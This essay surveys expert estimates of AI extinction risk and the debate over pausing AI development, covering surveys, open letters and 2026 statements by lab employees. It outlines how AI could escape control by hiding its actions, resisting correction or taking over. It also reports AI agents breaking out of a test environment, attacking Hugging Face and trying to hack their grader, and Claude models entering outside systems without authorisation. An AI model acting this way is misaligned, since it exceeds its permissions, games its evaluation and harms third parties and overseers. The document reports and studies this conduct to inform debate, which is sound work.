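# Expert estimates of AI extinction risk and the public debate over pausing AI development

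## What is being estimated, and what a pause would stop

Many researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their own future. Many of them estimate the probability of this, informally called p(doom). Some conclude that companies should stop developing the most capable systems, or at least slow down. Others in the field think the danger is imaginary, or that stopping would make matters worse. The debate is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because people use "p(doom)" for several different outcomes and "pause" for several different policies.

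### How AI could escape human control

The fear of extinction concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the leading companies say they aim to build it. The term "frontier AI" commonly refers to those companies and to the most capable general models at a given time.

The argument starts from how developers make these models. They train a model on examples and feedback until its outputs score well, rather than writing rules for the behaviour they want, and they cannot fully predict what else it will do. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and small experiments already show how it can go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes an AI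 agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. During training the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that an answer was right but did not improve the answers.

This does no harm in a game. It would matter in a system that could make long plans and carry them out, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective. A system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore hide what it was doing or resist correction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of this requires a conscious or hostile machine, but also that the argument is conditional and a capable AI need not seek power.

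Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. People who expect extinction usually add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Capabilities could then far exceed the human level before anyone had checked the results. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, made this argument to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. A system that is no longer under human control, and that has other uses for land and energy, has no particular reason to leave people what they need to live.

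In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, since agents still lost track of long tasks and failed at basic steps. But by September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, had found a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment together in one real incident (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

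Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and graded the case for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. Three of the six reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence. The reviewers also point out that weak evidence about older models does not refute an argument about stronger ones. That is fair, but it leaves the case for extinction risk resting mainly on reasoning about systems nobody has been able to test.

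### Which outcome, and by when

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain their influence over where civilisation goes.

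A disaster that killed a hundred million people would be none of these. Humans live in scattered places and different circumstances, and some would probably adapt. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction therefore has to show not only that it could start a catastrophe, but also why every attempt to intervene, survive or recover would fail. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster. Governments and firms could hand decisions over to AI one at a time, each for sensible reasons, until they could not realistically take them back.

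Public discussion tends to merge different outcomes, such as human extinction and disempowerment. A researcher could, without contradiction, estimate a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of disempowerment, and a journalist could truthfully report either figure as that researcher's p(doom).

The time span makes as much difference. Some estimates cover the next decade, some run to 2100, and some have no end date. As an illustration, a steady risk of 0.5% a year would add up to about 5% over ten years and about 31% by 2100, and would approach 100% with no end date. Few people believe the risk is steady, and those who worry most tend to place it around the arrival of superintelligence. Some estimates also carry a condition, such as "if companies build superintelligence with present methods", and a speaker who doubts that the condition will hold would give a much lower overall estimate.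 Two people who quote 5% and 30% may therefore agree about the risk but have different periods or conditions in mind.

### Stopping, slowing and being ready to stop

A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving models above some level of capability. A prohibition, as campaigners now use the word, is a ban on building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting development.

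A more cautious option is to prepare for a pause without starting one. Governments could track the large computing centres where companies train models, work out how inspectors would check that a training run had stopped, and agree on what would trigger a halt. Someone can support all of that and still oppose a pause today. A headline saying that an expert "backs an AI pause" could refer to any of these positions, and the only way to tell is to read what the person signed or wrote. Up to 2025, this was mostly one of three short texts.

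### Three public texts, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the earliest pause proposal covered here. It came about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The halt had to be public and verifiable, and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them.

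The proposed six-month pause would have stopped less than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explains that AI research in general would continue and existing products could stay on the market. The pause applied to training models bigger than GPT-4, which only a handful of companies could do. Regulators could set the limit by the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers took as a reasonable guide to a model's power. The six months were not an estimate of how long it would take to make AI safe, since the FAQ admits that the larger reforms the organisers wanted, including new regulators and systems for tracking computing power, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

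Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became news on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, signed too. Pranksters added some false names before the organisers tightened their checks, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for many years, refused to sign. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little".

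No laboratory paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything the companies had sped up. Some of the letter's best-known backers had not expected a pause. Musk told a conference in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023), and Tegmark told Albergotti that he had mainly wanted to make the conversation respectable.

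The letter did better by that standard. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the organisers pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. It is doubtful how much of this they can take credit for, since politicians had also just seen what GPT-4 could do. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done damage. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he accused its authors of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. By then the organisers had moved on from the six-month pause. Their September release asked for regulation, and Aguirre was talking to Axios about "slowing down".

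The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, did not address remedies. The San Francisco non-profit published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. More surprisingly, the chief executives of the three leading developers also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed and specified that the risk came from "advanced, future AI systems".

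The sentence contains no probability, date or demand. People who put the risk at 1% could sign it, as could people who put it at 50% and people who opposed any pause. Hinton and Bill Gates both signed, and in June Fortune named both as critics of the March letter. The organisers kept the statement broad deliberately, because they wanted to create common knowledge that serious people took the danger seriously, and with those names they largely succeeded. But the statement was not binding, and the companies whose chief executives had signed it went on training larger models.

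The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 again made a demand. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The organisers' preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to loss of civil liberties, threats to national security and extinction, so a signature does not show which of these outcomes a person fears.

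Hinton and Bengio signed again. The other signatories were far more politically diverse than in 2023. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 800 people had signed by launch day, and the institute's count has since passed 134,000. The statement has not led to a prohibition.

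Supporters of the superintelligence statement disagreed about what it asked for. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, in the organisers' announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Another scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Axios called it a pause in its headline, *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that any reasonable way of carrying it out would barely affect AI development over the next few years.

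The move from a fixed period to a condition made the demand much tougher in one respect. After the six-month pause proposed in 2023, companies could have resumed training whatever anyone had learned in the meantime, unless a government stopped them. Under the 2025 wording, they may not build superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied, which might never happen. The 2023 letter had already said that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but in 2025 that principle became the entire demand.

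In another respect, the demand became milder. The 2023 pause would have blocked training runs that companies were about to start, while the 2025 prohibition covers a kind of system nobody had yet built. The signatories did not say how a regulator would recognise such a system in advance or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected to this lack of detail. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a public statement of agreement is useful because it gives people a reason to work out the details.

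## What experts say when they are surveyed

Signing these texts did not involve giving a probability. Several research groups have asked experts for one, and the typical answer ranges from well under 1% among people with a record of accurate forecasting to 25% among people who work on existential risk. Some of that gap is disagreement, but much of it comes from who answered and how the question was worded, which headlines usually leave out.

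### The 5% figure

The best-known number comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each participant got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

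The broadest question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version added the words "within the next 100 years", and its 655 respondents had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The last version was about the same outcome arising from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Among its 661 respondents, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

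These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and large enough that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of three percentage points between the means. Naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction feel more likely. The time limit made little difference, so either respondents thought nearly all the risk falls within a century or many of them paid little attention to the date.

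Almost everyone also answered a fourth question. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

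About 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. They were divided on whether AI should slow down. When asked what pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

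Expert opinion on slowing AI development may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Differences in the question and sample could explain part of the shift, but so could three years of rapid progress.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and listed the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 edition is the latest with published figures. That edition is already dated. Its respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but it took about three. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites as evidence the collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Nobody knows what the same researchers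 would now say about extinction.

### Who answered, and who paid

Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to participate after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam participated but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

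Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had ignored hers, and that the answers therefore come from junior people and those keen to have a say. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and counts AI among the main threats to humanity.

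Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so sceptics did not drop out when extinction came up. A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. Much of the funders' money went on paying respondents $50 each, to bring in people who did not care about the subject.

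Her best evidence is a comparison within the sample. The survey asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only about 10% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

That is a good answer to the charge that AI safety enthusiasts produced the headline number. It doesn't show how the 85% who did not respond would have answered, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some non-response bias probably remains. At least one known bias would lower the overall estimate, because people who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk but were less likely to respond.

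Dietterich is right that respondents had to assume human-level AI in the fourth question, but they did not have to in the other three, and the fourth produced the lowest mean. A more damaging problem, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that its wording combines extinction with disempowerment. There are signs that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI "wipes out humanity" overstated their answers.

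### Forecasters who argued for months

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and experts in many fields have made poor predictions about their own subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023.

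After months of discussion, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Individuals disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

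One explanation was that participants had not engaged with the other side's best arguments. To test this, in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, for weeks of reading and discussion. Neither side changed its estimates much. The concerned group, all experts, finished with a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, finished at 0.12%.

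The participants then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point. If that is right, new evidence in the next few years will not resolve most of the disagreement.

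The groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The sceptics mainly doubted that advanced AI would destroy humanity this century, but they did not think it was bound to turn out well.

### The 2026 panel

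The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June. The question that drew the most attention was whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

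These figures are estimates of the chance of a serious accident, not of p(doom). Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, and a long power cut across a large region could cost $100 billion. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters, the group that rated extinction so improbable in 2022, gave the higher figure. They are at least as ready as the experts to expect a serious accident, so a general faith in the safety of AI cannot explain their low estimates of extinction risk.

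The panel's closest question to extinction was how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

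The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 differed fivefold between the two scenarios. An expert's single estimate combines both scenarios, weighted by how fast that expert thinks AI will improve. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would occur and frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Surveys of lesser harms can produce more alarming figures than surveys of extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts results from an expert survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Those experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. That is far above the panel's 1% for 2030 under rapid progress, but "catastrophic harm" can mean far less than killing 800 million people.

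A survey can also avoid probabilities. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), supported by the Future of Life Institute, a majority of US national security experts judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Experts could give that answer whether they thought the risk was 1% or 30%.

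### People who work on the risk

The highest medians come from people who work professionally on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

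The question did not name a cause, so this was not strictly an estimate of AI risk. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and was thinking mostly of the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. The respondents knew the subject well but still used "disempowerment" to mean several different things.

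The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. Critics complained that the invitations favoured one circle of like-minded people, that these people had read some of the same memos at the meeting, and that their answers were then presented as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers thought the memos had less influence than the critics suggested, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

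Even within this community, estimates vary widely by employer. A 2021 survey asked 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. The median answer was 30%. It was 70% among the five respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, and 26% among those from OpenAI.

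### Named estimates

Most of the numbers in the news come from individuals. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving estimates "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He says he is not claiming precision and uses the figure to convey that several basic questions about AI safety are unresolved. He expects what people do over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, but he doesn't say when the deaths would occur.

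Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% in an August 2026 CNN interview that Scribner quotes, and added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner also lists Elon Musk at about 20%, Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

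Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and later founded AMI Labs, agrees with Hinton that any figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%, compared with 20% for Bengio and above 95% for Yudkowsky.

Lists of experts' estimates can leave out what each number measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, gives a figure of 46% for Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, in a list that follows a sentence about extinction risk. The number comes from a 2023 post, where it was Christiano's probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%.

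He has given no number in his more recent statements. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Forbes Australia reported that in November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with a colleague's estimate that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction.

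The table lists these estimates, but few of the rows measure the same thing. A time span of "none given" means the speaker or survey did not set a limit.

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same, through loss of control | None given | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
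| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI | None given | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 project | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 project | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | Median 20% |
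| Panel experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Same | By end of 2050 | Median 70% |
| Panel experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | Same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Existential risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
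| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% (reported) |
| Irving | Everyone dies | None given | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged | Ten years from powerful AI | 46% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
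| Bengio | "Doom" | None given | 20% |
| Musk | "Doom" | None given | About 20% |
| Hinton | "Doom" | None given | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | None given | Below 0.01% |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The choice of respondents matters more than anything else in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event on AI existential risk almost the same question as AI Impacts' broadest one. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. These differences may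 explain some of the gap, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction risk and was not a random sample.

People who think a risk is large are more likely to work on it, but they may also learn things that others have missed, so this kind of selection does not make them wrong. Ordinary AI researchers are selected too. Someone who thought in 2015 that the field might kill everyone had a good reason not to join it, and those who did join have careers that depend on its continuing. No group of experts on this subject is neutral, so a survey's median mostly reflects the group surveyed.

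Wording can change an answer even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated AI's existential risk in two formats. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believes the risk is one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why such a person would answer 5%. That seems right for people who work with probabilities, though it does not show which format gives the better estimate.

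How a question is asked affects researchers' answers too. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. Although the two questions sound almost the same, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The choice of answer options can also influence responses. One survey of AI risk researchers offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which suggests to respondents that low answers are normal.

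The summary figure also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 were skewed in the same way, which is why a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% can both be correct. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean gives every answer equal weight, including those of a few very worried people, and is appropriate only if their judgement deserves as much trust as anyone else's.

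Risk estimates that cover different time spans need converting to the same period before anyone can compare them. Hubinger's figure is roughly 10% over ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 0.9895, so the annual risk is about 1.05%. The summit's median of 25% before 2100, spread evenly over some 74 years, comes to about 0.4% a year, or just under 4% a decade. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a greater immediate danger, although its percentage is lower. The conversion assumes a steady risk, so it only puts the two figures on the same scale.

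For a 2025 study of why people disagree about AI, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The camps agreed more than their public disputes suggest, since 78% of all respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

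Field's result could mean that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who already worry are the ones who read about them. The 2023 project with sceptics and concerned experts is evidence against the first explanation, because the sceptics spent weeks on those arguments and still put the risk at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments does not explain the superforecasters' low estimates, though it may explain why some AI researchers are relaxed.

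## How the warnings reached a mass audience in 2026

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate is no more precise than the others in the table, but it made news in September 2026 because he leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies building the AI he was warning about, and posted it in support of a colleague who had just resigned.

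Much of that year's alarm came from employees, and some of it followed an incident in which AI agents attacked another company. That made the warnings harder to dismiss than an open letter from outsiders. Still, most of the people giving the warnings asked for much less than a pause. The agreement that six companies signed at the White House at the end of September included even less than they had asked for.

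### An option to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, which is different from calling for a pause.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies endorsed a similar idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. The statement says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and society might need to "buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI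 development".

They asked for nothing else. Their employers did not have to change any plans, and governments might build the tools and never use them. The request also covered only automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research.

The signatories drew more attention to this modest request than it would otherwise have received. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and several senior people at Google. Dario Amodei also signed, the only chief executive among the twenty names the organisers listed first. People running the research were now saying that they might need someone to slow them down, whereas the best-known supporters of a pause in 2023 had mostly worked outside the companies they wanted to stop.

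The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did not all have the same concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down together to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted people to be "intentional about how it is introduced to the world". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly for creating common knowledge, and hoped the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, the statement attracted many signatories partly because it left so much open.

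### The attack on Hugging Face

That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI left the environment the company had meant them to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) later described a swarm of agents attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. It said that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the agents also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that evaluated their performance.

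Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But OpenAI took the incident seriously enough to pause parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. No laboratory had paused even part of its development in response to the 2023 letter. OpenAI still released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause was probably narrow or brief, unless Astra was already finished when the pause began.

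Other companies had similar problems, though Amodei considered them less severe. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed a testing incident. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

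The incident's relevance to extinction risk is a matter of judgement. It shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, and can cooperate while doing it, even outside a laboratory, but not that they would have been hard to stop. Amodei extrapolated from the incident, worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

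That would easily exceed the $100 billion threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about serious AI accidents. But Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do within a year, not predicting that it would happen. Even an internet-wide botnet would be very far from killing everyone. The incident made loss of control easier to imagine but did little to settle how it would lead to extinction.

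### From an essay to a resignation

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's AI agents were now doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

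OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the company's website. It opens with a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that people alive today would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Three years later, internal results had given him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current pace into recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

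In the most quoted sentence, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a serious statement from someone in his position, but it is compatible with scaling at maximum speed for a little longer and more slowly after that. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but gave no date, and he thought the problem required "broader interventions", including international coordination.

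Part of his reason was that one of the main safety techniques, he reported, was becoming less effective. In this technique, developers check the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer for signs of trouble. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post also called *An Alien Mind* (2026), summarised the remedy as slower scaling and faster work on alignment. Pachocki hoped that AI systems would do much of the alignment work themselves.

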